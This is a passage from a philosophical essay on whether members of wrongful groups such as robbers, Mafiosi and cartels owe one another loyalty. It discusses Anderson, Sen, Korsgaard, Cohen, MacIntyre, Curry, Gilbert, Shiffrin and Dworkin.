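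Anderson can reply that Schinner is calculating what would benefit an independent agent. If a person has to decide who she is before any principle of choice applies to her, that calculation can't show that she should see herself as an independent agent. This reply is fair, but it also weakens Anderson's own appeal to experience. The advantages of global cooperation are advantages to somebody, so Anderson has to decide whose advantage counts before she can use them to show which group a person should identify with.

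A further difficulty is that Anderson's route to identifying with humanity starts from problems that people can't solve within their narrower groups, and the robbers don't have such a problem. They want short sentences, and they can get them by sticking together. If they identified with the public and confessed, both would get longer sentences. Members of a conspiracy might start to look beyond it if it were failing, but they have no practical reason to while it succeeds.

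The best answer is probably that robbers also have interests outside robbery. A robber wants to keep his own belongings, and he would expect his neighbours to tell the police what they saw if someone broke into his house. He already relies on reasons that he shares with householders, so he can't consistently treat "keep quiet about a burglary if it suits you" as a reason for everyone. This is a good argument against most robbers, but not against one who asks nothing of his neighbours or the police and expects to defend his house himself.

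A robber might choose his team by asking which would best serve his aims. The philosopher Susan Hurley suggested that an individual can see that a group he belongs to could achieve outcomes he prefers to any he could achieve alone. Gold and Colman reply that this judges groups by the individual's goals, and that if individuals and groups can both be agents, instrumental rationality gives no reason to favor the individual's goals over the group's. Judging from a neutral standpoint, as a utilitarian would, doesn't solve the problem either, because taking that standpoint already means adopting a moral aim. In any case, a robber who followed Hurley's suggestion would choose the pair, where he gets 3, over the wider group, where he gets 1.

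Anderson can accept most of this. She never meant people to choose their group by instrumental reasoning, and Gold and Colman leave open whether a Kantian theory, which judges people's ends as well as their means, could guide that choice. But Schinner notes that defenders of rational choice theory may then say she has changed the subject from whether people with given aims should cooperate to which aims they should have.

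### Does the larger group always come first?

Suppose a person does identify with humanity, as well as with her family and friends. Schinner asks why humanity should take priority, and whether giving it priority would settle anything. If the wind band and the football club hold events on the same evening, a musician who plays football can't decide between them by reflecting that she is a club member or a human being. Giving priority to the wider group works only when one group contains the other. The robbers face this kind of conflict because they are also citizens, and so does a police officer who is covering for a colleague.

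But if the larger group's interests always take priority, an individual could never put his own interests ahead of those of a group he belongs to. An independent agent seems to be a group of one, and every other group he belongs to is larger. An employee would then have to work overtime whenever the firm's interests required it, which hardly seems rational.

Anderson's own example is a harder case because the wife is one member of the family, so the rule supports the family against her. To reach Anderson's conclusion, we have to appeal to a wider community whose members can ask whether wives in general should bear such burdens. That community helps the wife by giving her objection as much weight as her husband's, which a family of two could also do. The group's size seems to matter less than whether everyone affected has an equal say.

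Schinner also points out that a person's friendships may matter far more to her sense of who she is than her membership of humanity. Anderson could answer that humanity comes first when people choose principles, but that they needn't put its interests first in everything they do. Everyone could accept a principle that lets people spend more on their own children than on strangers' children, or go home at the end of a shift. It is much less likely that everyone could accept one that lets them hide their friends' robberies.

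Another of Schinner's objections is harder to answer. If a person has to choose which identity to act on before she applies any principle of choice, she can't base that choice on the costs and benefits she sees from one of those identities. Schinner imagines a party member who would have to fly home from abroad to vote. The cost of the flight seems a good reason for her not to decide as a party member, even if the party would not excuse her.

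The robber is in a similar position. How badly the public will suffer should surely affect whether he puts his partner or the public first. On Anderson's account, he can consider that harm only after he has adopted a "we" that includes the public, and by then he has already chosen whom to put first.

### Sen on choosing between identities

Sen shares Anderson's suspicion of narrow loyalties but does not rank groups by how inclusive they are. In *Justice and Identity*, Sen (2014) observes that people widely agree that justice requires more than loyalty to oneself, but disagree about how much further it must extend. He warns against letting nationality, religion or race settle the matter. Everyone belongs to many groups, and each person should use reason to decide which takes priority. He also says that impartiality must be open rather than closed, so that people don't confine it to their own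 nation or ethnic group. Two robbers who divide the money equally show only closed impartiality, since they are impartial only toward each other.

This may require less of the robbers than Anderson does, because a robber can consider his victims' objections fairly without feeling that he is on a team with them.

Madva, Gasdaglis and Doberneck (2023), in *Duties of social identity?*, agree with Sen that nobody has only one identity, but doubt that people can always separate their identities and rank them. Sen says that an Australian citizen of Indian origin has to decide which side to support when the two countries play a test match. Madva and colleagues find this implausible, since a fan may discover which side she wants to win. More seriously, they argue that asking a Black feminist whether her Blackness or her feminism comes first assumes that she can separate the two, and forces her to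 choose between options that other people have defined.

The wife in Anderson's example could make a similar complaint. If everyone around her thinks that a good mother gives up her job, asking her to rank motherhood against her other commitments takes for granted a claim she may want to dispute. Sen and Anderson could both accept this point without abandoning their views. When people reason about their identities, they can question what an identity requires as well as how important it is.

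People can also share an identity without feeling loyal to one another. *Sen's Identities*, a chapter on Sen's account, argues that identity is necessary but not sufficient for solidarity, and that Sen neglects the non-rational side of identity. Schinner similarly argues that it is easy to identify as a human being, but much harder to identify with all other human beings and trust them as partners in a common project. A robber who knows he is a citizen may still feel no loyalty to the householder and a great deal to the man in the next cell.

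### Does the principle depend on the identity?

Pauer-Studer agrees with Anderson that how people see themselves affects what they feel committed to, but not that it affects whether a principle is valid. If a robber should consider his victims, he should do so because it is right, whether or not he thinks of them as part of "us". Otherwise he could escape the obligation by declining to identify with them.

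Pauer-Studer also finds Anderson ambivalent about what justifies a principle. When Anderson says that egoism would be better for some women, she treats principles of choice as tools that suit different circumstances. But she also claims that people who act together must adopt a principle that is also a basic principle of morality, which makes morality part of rationality. Pauer-Studer finds the first, pragmatic view more plausible, but says that it needs moral standards from somewhere else.

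Anderson's own examples support this. She approves of a wife who resists her family's demands, but thinks it would be better if two robbers gave in to the public's demands. The natural explanation is that the family is asking the wife for more than her fair share, while the public is asking the robbers to answer for what they took. This explanation rests on fairness and would be just as good if the wife thought of herself only as a wife and the robbers only as robbers.

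Anderson could answer that a principle can be valid without moving anyone. A robber who has never imagined having to justify himself to his victims is unlikely to be persuaded by being told he should. He may first have to see them as people he shares something with. This seems right, and it gives identity a role in helping people recognise moral reasons. But the role is smaller than Anderson wanted, because identity doesn't explain what makes those reasons good.

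Pauer-Studer's alternative, which she also finds in Sen, is that rational people reflect critically on their aims using several standards, only one of which is morality. They can therefore be fully committed to morally wrong aims. On this view, two robbers may have thought carefully about what they were doing and stayed loyal to each other at real risk to themselves. One can still say they acted wrongly without having to show that they were irrational or mistaken about who they were.

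## Can group membership be the source of moral obligation?

Anderson admitted that she could not show why a robber must identify with humanity. Christine Korsgaard, from whom she took the term "practical identity", thinks she can show this by starting from however the robber already sees himself. If Korsgaard is right, a robber who thinks his loyalty through will find that it commits him to respecting the people he robs. But because her theory explains obligation by how people see themselves, it may also oblige a loyal robber to keep silent, which team reasoning treated as merely rational.

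### From any identity to humanity

In lectures published in 1996, Korsgaard began from the fact that people can step back from their impulses. A person who wants something can notice that she wants it and ask whether this gives her a reason to act. She can't settle the question by appealing to another impulse, because she can ask the same thing about that one. She needs a principle for choosing among her impulses, and in adopting one she takes a view of who she is. Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, quotes a passage in which the possible views include seeing oneself as a friend, a member of a family or nation, an egoist, or a "wanton" who follows whatever desire comes along.

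Each of these identities gives a person reasons. If Susan is in trouble, Susan's friend has a reason to help. Each identity also creates obligations, because a person can't do certain things and still be who she takes herself to be. People express this when they say "I couldn't live with myself if I did that". Korsgaard calls an obligation unconditional if breaking it would destroy an identity that the person would rather die than lose.

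The argument so far doesn't yet protect outsiders. Korsgaard distinguishes the principle that a free person must act on some law she gives herself from the moral law, which requires her to act on principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together. The argument supports only the first principle, which doesn't settle whom a person's law must cover, so a robber's law may cover only his gang.

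Korsgaard then considers why any identity matters. Most identities are accidents of birth and circumstance, and a person can stop caring about them, but she will always need some identity in order to have reasons at all. When she lets her friendships or her country give her reasons, she treats meeting that need as important. She has the need because she is human, so she already values her own humanity. Brown sets this out as a chain of conditions in *Kantian Constructivism and the Normativity of Practical Identities*. To value anything rationally, a person needs reasons, and these come from some identity that she values. To value that identity rationally, she needs further reasons, which can come only from her being a rational human agent.

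Korsgaard accepts that consistency alone doesn't require a robber who values his own humanity to value the householder's. It requires him to grant that the householder's humanity gives her reasons, as his gives him reasons, but two enemies can grant each other that much and go on fighting. Korsgaard argues that reasons can't be private. She models this on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that no one else could in principle share, because a word has a meaning only if its user can get it wrong. If someone tells you in your own language to picture a yellow spot, you can hardly help doing so, and you have made a mistake if you picture a pink one. Korsgaard thinks that other people's reasons can enter our thinking in the same way and obligate us.

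### Cohen's Mafioso

The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied with the example of an idealised Mafioso, whom Brown also discusses. The Mafioso lives by a code of strength and honour and rejects the golden rule of treating others as you would like to be treated. If his nerve begins to fail when he has to kill someone, he can remind himself who he is and feel that he couldn't live with himself if he backed out. If this is how identity binds a decent person, it seems to bind the Mafioso too.

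The robber who stays silent is a milder case. He is tempted to confess, but he tells himself that men like him don't talk.

Korsgaard holds that the Mafioso's obligation to his code is real, "not just psychologically but normatively", because a law that someone makes for himself binds him until he makes another. Velleman quotes her saying that she could avoid trouble from critics by claiming that he only feels obliged, and declining to do so. But she also argues that if he asked why it matters that he be strong and honourable, he would find that it depends on the value of his humanity, and so of everyone's. He would then have to give up being a Mafioso. She calls his obligation to be a good person "deeper" than his obligation to his code.

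It isn't clear how much a deeper obligation protects the Mafioso's victims. Korsgaard says in a note that more fundamental laws need not always override less fundamental ones, and that she has no account of how to settle such conflicts. The Mafioso therefore has a genuine obligation to kill and a deeper one that he would discover if he reflected, which might or might not override the first.

### Does the Mafioso have enough reason to kill?

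Velleman thinks Korsgaard has given up more than this. He starts from another of Cohen's complaints, that a law you can repeal whenever you like doesn't bind you much. Korsgaard answers that a person can't change her mind without a reason, since someone who changed her principles with every new impulse wouldn't have a mind to change. On its own this answer is too weak, because a person who creates reasons by adopting principles can always adopt one that gives her a reason to change her mind. Velleman finds a better answer in Korsgaard's remark that people have to work with the desires they already have when they act. They can change their identities, and the desires that come with them, only gradually.

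This makes the law harder to escape, but it also weakens the case against murder. In Kant's theory, a man who kills has to will a general principle of killing in the same act, and he can't do so without contradicting himself, so the contradiction counts against that particular killing. Korsgaard's Mafioso adopted his principle years ago and doesn't have to adopt it again each time he kills, so the contradiction counts only against his being a Mafioso. Velleman concludes that the Mafioso may have sufficient reason to kill and also have reason to become someone who does not.

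Velleman still thinks the killing is wrong, because he holds that morality requires people to act only on reasons they could rationally have. On his reading, Korsgaard loses Kant's guarantee that wrongdoing is always irrational. The Mafioso might suddenly drop his gun and walk away for good. Velleman says this leap would be irrational given the man's commitments, but would leave him more rational than before.

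The delay matters a great deal to outsiders. The prisoner has reason to become a different sort of person over the next few years, but that doesn't help the robbery victims if the prosecutor's offer expires in the morning.

In *Deep Reflection*, Mitchell-Yellin (2016) defends the stricter view that immorality is always irrational. He argues that Velleman mixes his own account of human agency with Korsgaard's, and that both Cohen and Velleman overlook the role of inadequate reflection in immoral action. On this view, the Mafioso has not reflected enough.

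Suppose a bookkeeper makes a mistake in January and carries it forward. Her June total follows correctly from the figures in her ledger, but it is still wrong, and she has reason to correct it whether or not she has noticed. In the same way, if the Mafioso's own values commit him to respecting humanity, he has a reason to spare his victim tonight, even if it would take him years to see it. This seems a good answer to Velleman's point about time, but it works only if the argument from any identity to humanity is sound. The rules of arithmetic establish that the bookkeeper made a mistake. Without a sound argument, we have no similar basis for saying that the Mafioso hasn't reflected enough, and we would only mean that he hasn't reached the conclusion we wanted.

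In *The Mafioso Case*, Bagnoli (2009) argues that immoralists lack full autonomy, because proper practical reflection requires relating to other people as equals. She locates reason's authority over them in a change that it would make sense for them to undertake, and doesn't try to show that they are incoherent. Her account explains how somebody leaves the Mafia more believably than a charge of incoherence would. But the Mafioso may already relate to other members as equals and reflect with them at length about what honour requires, so Bagnoli needs a further reason why he must also treat the people he extorts as equals.

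Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, raises a different worry about Korsgaard's account, which holds that moral principles unify a person into a single agent. If so, a gangster who rejects those principles should lack unity, and it becomes hard to say whose will his crimes express. But bad actions are still actions, and a person must be unified enough to perform them. Pauer-Studer treats this as a general problem for theories that derive morality from the requirements of agency. Loyal criminals make the problem harder, because a gangster who never wavers may be more consistent than a decent man who often does.

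### Where the argument is most open to doubt

Brown makes two objections to the step from a particular identity to one's own humanity. He imagines Miguel, a physician, a patriot and a Catholic, whose new priest preaches against both euthanasia and nationalism. Miguel sees that he can't accept this as a physician or as a patriot, and within six months he has lost his faith. He has judged his Catholic identity by his other two, without ever considering it simply as a human being. A robber could similarly leave his gang because it makes him a bad father.

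Korsgaard could reply that Miguel's values commit him to humanity even though he never thinks about it, just as accepting the premises of a proof commits someone to a conclusion she hasn't drawn. Brown would then have to show that Miguel's values don't commit him to humanity, and the fact that Miguel thought about other things doesn't show that.

His other objection is harder to answer. Even if nobody can assess an identity without relying on her humanity, it doesn't follow that her humanity matters more than the identities she assesses. Brown's example is Teresa, a paramedic who tells injured people that their wounds aren't serious to keep them calm. If Kant was right about lying, she fails to respect their humanity fully, but she may still value it while putting her duties as a paramedic first. More generally, one thing can depend on another without being less important. Everything a person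 does depends on her being alive, yet people reasonably risk their lives for their children or their country. Similarly, a Mafioso could agree that his honour would mean nothing if his humanity had no value, and still put his honour first.

For outsiders, though, the weakest point is the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's. Erkan's (2025) *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy’s Objective Value* presents Korsgaard as arguing that the value we place on particular goals depends on our ability to confer value on them. Even if that is right, the robber has learned only that he and his choices matter. In her later essay *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard writes that when we take what is good for us to be "good absolutely", we express the value we necessarily place on ourselves. If the robber thinks his freedom is good absolutely, in a way that anyone should recognise,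 it is hard for him to deny the same of the householder's savings. But he can avoid this difficulty by claiming only that his freedom is good for him.

The argument about private reasons is meant to block this escape, but it seems to confuse understanding a reason with sharing it. When the householder begs the robber not to take her savings, he understands her, and may even use what she says to work out where she keeps them. According to Brown, the philosopher Thomas Nagel similarly objected that an egoist doesn't need private reasons in Korsgaard's sense, because he can admit that everyone's reasons are intelligible to everyone else and still act only on his own. Two robbers can likewise understand the householder's reasons and act together only on their own.

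### The case for loyalty

Communitarians, who hold that people's ties to particular communities are basic to morality, would say that nobody needs the foundation Korsgaard was looking for. Brown traces one version of their view to Aristotle, who observed that a doctor deliberates only about how to cure people, not whether to, since curing is a doctor's purpose. In *After Virtue*, Alasdair MacIntyre extends this idea to social practices in general. Someone who takes up chess or medicine accepts goals and standards that she didn't choose, and a chess player who asks why she should try to win has misunderstood what she is doing.

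MacIntyre defended loyalty to one's country in his 1984 lecture "Is Patriotism a Virtue?" People learn morality in the form it takes in their own community, he argued, and its rules make sense to them because of the goods they enjoy in that community's life. They also need its other members to hold them to those rules. So on his view, people who try to judge their country from no particular standpoint cut themselves off from what made them able to judge. Patriots can still oppose their government. In MacIntyre's account, Adam von Trott, a German diplomat whom the Nazis executed after the July 1944 plot against Hitler, acted out of loyalty to Germany. Patriots exempt from criticism only the nation itself, understood as a project that began before them and that they want to see continue.

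Andrew Oldenquist's 1982 paper "Loyalties" distinguishes loyalty from admiration. If a woman valued her country only for its fair courts and beautiful rivers, she would have to value any other country with similar courts and rivers just as much. A loyal citizen cares about her country because it is hers. Oldenquist thought that loyalties mark out the groups within which people are willing to universalise their judgements and treat equals equally. On this view, someone who claims to be impartial between all human beings is also loyal to a group, though a very large one.

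These seem good descriptions of how most people live, and hardly anyone would want to be raised by parents who felt no special loyalty to their children. But loyalty becomes a problem when a group can gain at another's expense. Suppose a village can build a dam that brings it 5 units of benefit but does 8 units of harm to the next village downstream. Loyal villagers upstream will support the dam and those downstream will oppose it, and both groups will be right about what their loyalty requires.

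MacIntyre accepted this consequence. He thought that patriots might have to fight for their community when resources were scarce, and he conceded that liberals were right to call patriotism a permanent source of moral danger. He answered that liberal morality is dangerous too, because it weakens the ties that make people willing to act morally. Even if he is right, his answer doesn't give the village downstream any ground for complaint.

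Oldenquist could appeal to the valley as a wider community, whose members would reject a dam that leaves them 3 worse off overall. But this appeal motivates only villagers who already feel some loyalty to the valley. Anderson's appeal to humanity has the same limitation.

Members can also criticise their group by asking what it is for. Brown discusses Elizabeth Anscombe's example of Nazis who are about to die and decide that killing Jews is a fitting way for them to spend their last hour. The French philosopher Vincent Descombes answers that real Nazis have other identities. He imagines a university rector who belongs to the Nazi party and believes that serving its leader is also his duty as rector. The rector is mistaken, because universities exist to promote knowledge. By the same reasoning, a police officer who hides a colleague's assault on a prisoner is failing as a police officer, even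 if he is a good friend.

This argument is useful against the police officer, since the public also relies on the police to serve their purpose. It doesn't work against a cartel, because keeping prices high is the purpose of the agreement and the managers who do it best are the best members. Brown also points out that a rector could see clearly that good Nazis make bad rectors and still choose to be a good Nazi, and Descombes gives no reason why he shouldn't.

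Korsgaard replies to communitarians that when they argue that people need particular ties, they make a claim about all human beings, and so have already taken up a standpoint wider than any community. This seems right, but its implications are limited. A mother can believe that every child needs a devoted parent without having to be devoted to every child. It would be much stranger for her to believe this and see nothing wrong in taking other children's parents away. The communitarian's argument may therefore give him some reason not to destroy other people's communities, even if it doesn't require him to help them.

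Faria, Anomaly and Willy (2024), in *Enlightened Tribalism*, defend group loyalty differently, arguing that groups without it won't last. They use "tribalism" to mean favouring one's own group, which they think gives people meaning and a sense of security. They argue that people have limited altruism and attention, so they have to choose where to direct them, and that favouring one's own group doesn't require hostility towards others. They also note that groups can cooperate with each other for mutual gain.

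Loyalty to a group can harm outsiders even when its members feel no hostility toward them. Firms that fix prices have nothing against their customers, but they favour one another, and the customers pay more as a result. To condemn the cartel, a defender of loyalty has to accept that outsiders may rightly object to some ways of favouring insiders. Faria and colleagues want to distinguish tribalism that helps people flourish from tribalism that causes "unnecessary suffering". If that includes the suffering of outsiders, they need a standard that doesn't come from loyalty.

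### Morality as a way of cooperating

Faria and colleagues rely on the view that morality evolved through competition between groups and mainly helped people cooperate within their own group. Many scientists who have no interest in defending tribalism accept some version of this view. If morality developed because it helped people work together, members of a gang or a cartel would naturally feel that they owe each other loyalty.

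The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry has developed this idea into a theory that he calls morality-as-cooperation. It treats morality as a collection of solutions to the problems of cooperation that recur in human life, and predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour:

- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
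- dividing disputed resources fairly
- respecting prior possession

Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the prediction in "Is It Good to Cooperate?" (2019), using ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies. They looked for passages that described one of the seven behaviours and recorded whether the people described thought it good or bad. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people admired someone who stole openly from others because it showed that he wasn't afraid of them. Most of the seven behaviours appeared in most of the societies, about equally often in every region of the world.

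This is impressive evidence that people approve of cooperation wherever ethnographers have looked, although it depends on what the ethnographers chose to record. It also leaves out the neighbours' views. If a society praises its warriors' bravery, that counts in favour of the theory, regardless of what the people they raided thought.

A well-run cartel fits almost everything on Curry's list. The firms help their group and return favours. They divide the market into agreed shares, leave each other's existing customers alone and follow the lead of the largest firm. A sales manager who says nothing to investigators may also be brave. The only item missing is help for relatives, which a family business could provide.

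Curry could reply that a cartel is cooperating in one game and cheating in another. Buyers and sellers also have a cooperative relationship, which depends on sellers competing honestly. So the theory can explain why buyers condemn the cartel as well as why its members value loyalty. It doesn't establish whose judgement is correct, because both groups are protecting a form of cooperation that benefits them.

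The psychologist Michael Tomasello describes how a sense of obligation might have grown out of working together. In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), he proposes that early humans had to find food in partnership and came to see their partners as equally deserving. A 2011 study by Katharina Hamann, Tomasello and their colleagues offers some support. Three-year-olds shared rewards more equally with another child when the two had worked together for them than when they had worked separately or been lucky, and chimpanzees showed no such effect. Tomasello suggests that later, as groups grew and competed, people came to identify with their whole culture and to see its norms as the right way for anyone to behave.

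In practice, "anyone" meant anyone in the group. Tomasello's account helps explain how members of a criminal gang can regard their code as more than a convenient arrangement. They worked together for the money, they feel each has earned his share, and informing seems simply wrong to them. The long history of these feelings doesn't weaken the householder's claim to the money.

In *Moral Tribes* (2013), the philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene argues that moral feelings evolved to make people put their group's interests ahead of their own, but that they work badly in conflicts between groups, because each group's feelings support its own way of doing things. He recommends that people in such conflicts stop relying on those feelings and reason as utilitarians do, counting everyone's happiness equally.

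Greene can therefore condemn a cartel, though perhaps not for the reason its customers would give. Suppose a drink costs 2 to make, and 80 customers value it at 5 and another 20 at 2.5. When firms compete, the price is 2, everyone buys, and the customers are 250 better off in total. When the firms fix the price at 3, only the 80 buy. The customers are then 160 better off and the firms make 80, for a total of 240. The cartel has cost its customers 90, and most of their complaint is about the 80 that went to the firms. The overall loss is only 10, and even that would disappear if a unit of money gave the firms' owners an eighth more happiness than it gave the customers.

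Greene has to argue for this standard rather than draw it from the history of moral feelings, because that history explains the robbers' contempt for informers just as well as the public's anger at robbers who won't talk. An explanation of why people make a moral judgement can give us reason to trust it less, for example if it shows that they would have made the same judgement whether or not it was true. But if that casts doubt on the robbers' sense of loyalty, it may cast the same doubt on the public's sense of fairness. Which of them is right depends on the reasons each can give for their judgement, and we can't learn those from evolutionary history.

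Faria and colleagues give evolution a larger role. They imagine a population with two clusters of genes. People with the first cooperate with outsiders only when it benefits their own group, while people with the second are generous even when nobody returns the favour. Over time, the first kind will have more descendants. They add that poorer and more tribal countries have higher birth rates today, although poverty alone might explain this. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, whom they criticise, believe that people can extend their moral concern very widely once they have enough resources and security. Faria and colleagues answer that disasters and scarcity will eventually return.

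Much of this dispute is about whether people can sustain concern for everyone. That question has some moral relevance, since people can't have a duty to do what is impossible for them. But even if nobody can care about strangers as much as friends, firms can compete without caring about their customers at all, and most do.

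## Do members of a wrongful group owe one another loyalty?

A robber may feel sure that it would be wrong to inform on his partner, but explaining how that feeling evolved can't establish whether he owes his partner anything. Philosophers have noticed since antiquity that thieves need some justice among themselves, but they have drawn very different conclusions from this.

### Justice among thieves

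In Book 1 of Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus claims that injustice is stronger and more profitable than justice. Socrates asks whether a state, an army or a band of robbers could act at all if its members injured one another, and Thrasymachus admits that it could not. Socrates argues that completely unjust men would attack each other as well as their victims, so robbers who work together must retain some justice and are only "half-villains". He concludes that injustice can't be the source of their strength.

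In Plato's Republic, Socrates replies to Thrasymachus that even robbers must treat each other justly if they are to act together. This is a good reply if the robbers' restraint really is a kind of justice. But selfish robbers might show the same restraint because they hope to work together again, or because they fear being killed if they talk, as members of the Mafia do. Even if the restraint is justice, the robbers' victims have no reason to be glad of it, since they would be better off if the robbers betrayed each other.

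In *City of God*, written in the early fifth century, Augustine observes that robbers keep peace with their comrades so that they can attack everyone else's peace more effectively and safely. He infers that everyone, even people who live by violence, wants some kind of peace. He thinks the robbers' peace hardly deserves the name compared with that of just people, but he doesn't dismiss it entirely. He likens it to a man hanging upside down, whose body still holds together although every part is in the wrong place.

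Augustine also uses the comparison to criticize governments. In the chapter *How Like Kingdoms Without Justice are to Robberies*, he points out that a robber band has a ruler, a pact among its members and an agreed way to divide the loot. If it grows until it can seize cities, people start calling it a kingdom, though its members are as greedy as before and now simply go unpunished. Socrates took good order inside a group as a sign of justice, but Augustine thinks gangs and unjust kingdoms have it too.

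In *Of Political Society*, part of his 1751 book on morals, Hume focuses more on where the rules come from. He says robbers and pirates have to set up a new distributive justice among themselves and restore the laws of equity that they have broken with everyone else. He groups them with gamblers, wrestlers, and coachmen who meet on a narrow road. He argues that people need rules wherever they deal with one another, and that their common interest produces a standard of right and wrong "among the parties concerned".

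A robber who informs on his partner has done wrong in his partner's eyes, but Hume doesn't conclude that the rest of us should agree. He says that robbers keep their rules partly from "false honour", and elsewhere in the same section he says that the strength of a moral obligation depends on its usefulness. A rule of silence that is useful to two robbers harms everyone they rob.

### An agreement is an agreement

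Margaret Gilbert gives the robbers' rules more authority than Hume does. In *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation* (1993), she argues that an agreement is a decision people make jointly. In one innocent example, Mike agrees to walk the dog at three and Jane agrees to feed it at five. Most philosophers would call this an exchange of promises, but Gilbert objects that Jane's promise would then still stand after Mike had broken his, whereas in an ordinary agreement neither is bound once the other has broken it. On her account, each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the other, and once both have done so, they have a joint commitment that neither can cancel alone.

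Gilbert's account doesn't depend on what people have agreed to do, so she holds that an agreement creates an obligation even if one party made it at gunpoint or its purpose is wicked. But she doesn't think people must always keep their agreements. Someone who can save a life by missing a party should miss it, though he still breaks his agreement to go. Gilbert contrasts this with a woman who sees a child fall and break its arm, and a minute later sees an old man collapse with a heart attack. Her obligation to help the child at once disappears, so nobody would say she violated it by running to the man. An obligation of agreement, by contrast, stays in force until the parties release each other. Gilbert is inclined not to call it a moral obligation.

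Suppose our two robbers agreed before the robbery that neither would talk. On Gilbert's view, the one who confesses violates an obligation to his partner, and the partner has a standing to rebuke him that a stranger lacks. It may still be right for him to confess.

In *A Theory of Political Obligation*, a review of Gilbert's 2006 book of the same name, Lefkowitz thinks Gilbert has explained why a rebuke makes sense without showing any obligation behind it. In one of Gilbert's examples, Jack catches Carol burgling his house, and she makes him promise at gunpoint not to call the police. If he calls them anyway, Carol can say "But you promised!" Lefkowitz adds a second burglar, Fran, who extracted no promise. It would be bizarre for Fran to make the same complaint. Lefkowitz accepts that the promise explains this difference, but he doesn't think it gives Jack any reason not to call the police.

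The disagreement matters most when a prisoner confesses for selfish reasons. Gilbert holds that an obligation of joint commitment outranks inclination and self-interest, though moral reasons may outweigh it. On this view, a prisoner who confesses because he prefers a payoff of 4 to one of 3 acts against reason, while one who confesses for the sake of the people he robbed may not, even though the victims gain as much from either confession. Lefkowitz thinks Jack can call the police simply because he wants to without being irrational, and could say the same of the selfish prisoner.

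Jack, however, is an innocent man with a gun pointed at him, while our robber made his agreement freely, so Gilbert's other example is closer. Alice takes money from Belle and promises to kill Cass. Gilbert thinks that Alice should break this promise but that Belle can then demand compensation, because Belle has paid for an action and so in a sense owns it. Lefkowitz answers that Belle had no right to Cass's death, so Alice can't owe her anything for not killing Cass. He also finds it odd to call something a genuine reason if moral reasons always defeat it.

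His first answer seems right about the murder. His second objection has less force against agreements to keep quiet, because moral reasons don't always defeat them. If two friends have dodged a bus fare and agreed to say nothing, one could reasonably feel let down if the other reported them both for a small reward.

### Sharing the proceeds

The partner might complain instead that they took the risks together and shared the money, and now only one of them will be punished. In 1725 an English highwayman named John Everet sued his partner, Joseph Williams, for a fair share of their takings. The court dismissed the case and fined Everet's solicitors for bringing it. But a court may have its own reasons for refusing to enforce a bargain, so the dismissal doesn't prove that Williams treated Everet fairly.

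John Rawls's principle of fairness, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), would explain why Everet had no claim. Under this principle, if people restrict their own freedom in a joint scheme, those who have willingly accepted its benefits should do their part too. For example, someone who enjoys a shared garden should take a turn weeding it. But Rawls applies the principle only to arrangements that are just, or reasonably just in the circumstances. He compares unjust arrangements to extortion and concludes that even people who consent to them aren't bound by them.

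The comparison with extortion suits people who suffer from an unjust arrangement. It is less obvious why people who profit from one should also be freed from their obligations to each other. For example, a firm that joins a cartel and secretly undercuts the other members gains from their restraint while showing none itself. The principle of fairness usually condemns this, and nobody has extorted anything from the firm.

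A better explanation is that the benefits were never the insiders' to give. If the robbers took 20 from a householder and kept 10 each, the one who confesses did receive 10 with his partner's help, but he owes the householder for it. Similarly, the firm that cheats on a cartel has profited from the high prices its customers paid, and those customers would have the better claim to any repayment.

### Can a promise to do wrong bind anyone?

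Even if the robbers solemnly promised each other to keep silent, Seana Shiffrin's work suggests that such promises often don't bind. In "Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism" (2008), she argues that a promise transfers a right. A woman who promises to help a friend move house on Saturday gives him the right to decide whether she may do something else that day. She can transfer this right because the decision was hers. Alice never had the right to decide whether to kill Cass, so she can't transfer that right to Belle by promising.

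David Owens disagrees. In *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012), he argues that promises serve an interest people have in authority over what others do. People can have this interest even when it makes no other difference whether the promise is kept. He allows that a promise to do wrong can bind. The person who made it may then have to wrong somebody whatever she does, and usually she ought to break her word. On this view, Belle has a complaint against Alice, though a much weaker one than Cass would have had.

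For the prisoner, Shiffrin's argument depends on whether he was free to keep silent before he promised to. The law allows silence, but he may still owe his victims the truth. Anderson's remark that confessing would be morally better leaves open that it would be a good deed and not a duty. In that case, the decision was his to give to his partner, and confessing would wrong the partner. But if he owes his victims the truth, he had no right to promise silence.

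A robber could admit his own part and return his own 10 without naming his partner. The householder would still be 10 short. He might make up the rest himself, and the legal origin of the word "solidarity" is a good precedent for thinking that he should. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solidarity in Social and Political Philosophy* (2023), the word comes from a Roman and French legal term for an obligation in which each person is liable for the debts of all. If the robbers are bound in that sense, each owes the householder 20 until somebody has paid her. A robber who has paid in full can more plausibly claim that he may withhold his partner's name, unless the partner is likely to rob someone else.

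Owens's view is more convenient for the partner and requires less proof, since we don't have to decide exactly what the victims are entitled to know. But on this view, outsiders' interests can only be reasons for breaking the obligation and don't affect whether it exists.

### Duties that come with membership

Many robbers never promise each other anything, but they may still think partners owe each other loyalty, as brothers do. Philosophers use the term "associative duty" for a duty owed to others because one shares a group or relationship with them.

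In *Law's Empire* (1986), Ronald Dworkin proposed a test for when members of a group have real duties of loyalty to one another. They must regard their responsibilities as special to the group, as owed personally by each member to each of the others, and as expressing a general concern for one another's well-being. They must also show that concern equally for everyone in the group. A gang whose boss treats the younger men as expendable fails this test, but two robbers who split everything evenly and would look after each other's families might pass.

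Dworkin knew that a group could satisfy these conditions and still be unjust to outsiders. In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), he added that a group's practices create genuine obligations only if they are consistent with the equal importance of everyone's life and don't permit harm that this equal importance rules out. This requirement excludes the robbers on the basis of what people owe to everyone, without appealing to loyalty.

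People have obligations to their parents that they never chose, and John Horton argues in *Political Obligation* (1992) that it is a mistake to look for a further principle, such as consent, to explain them. He sees membership of a political community in much the same way. In "Associative Political Obligations" (1996), A. John Simmons replies that a local practice can't create a moral duty merely because people follow it and identify with it. People have followed and identified with some terrible practices. If we say that only decent practices count, then whatever makes them decent seems to create the duty.

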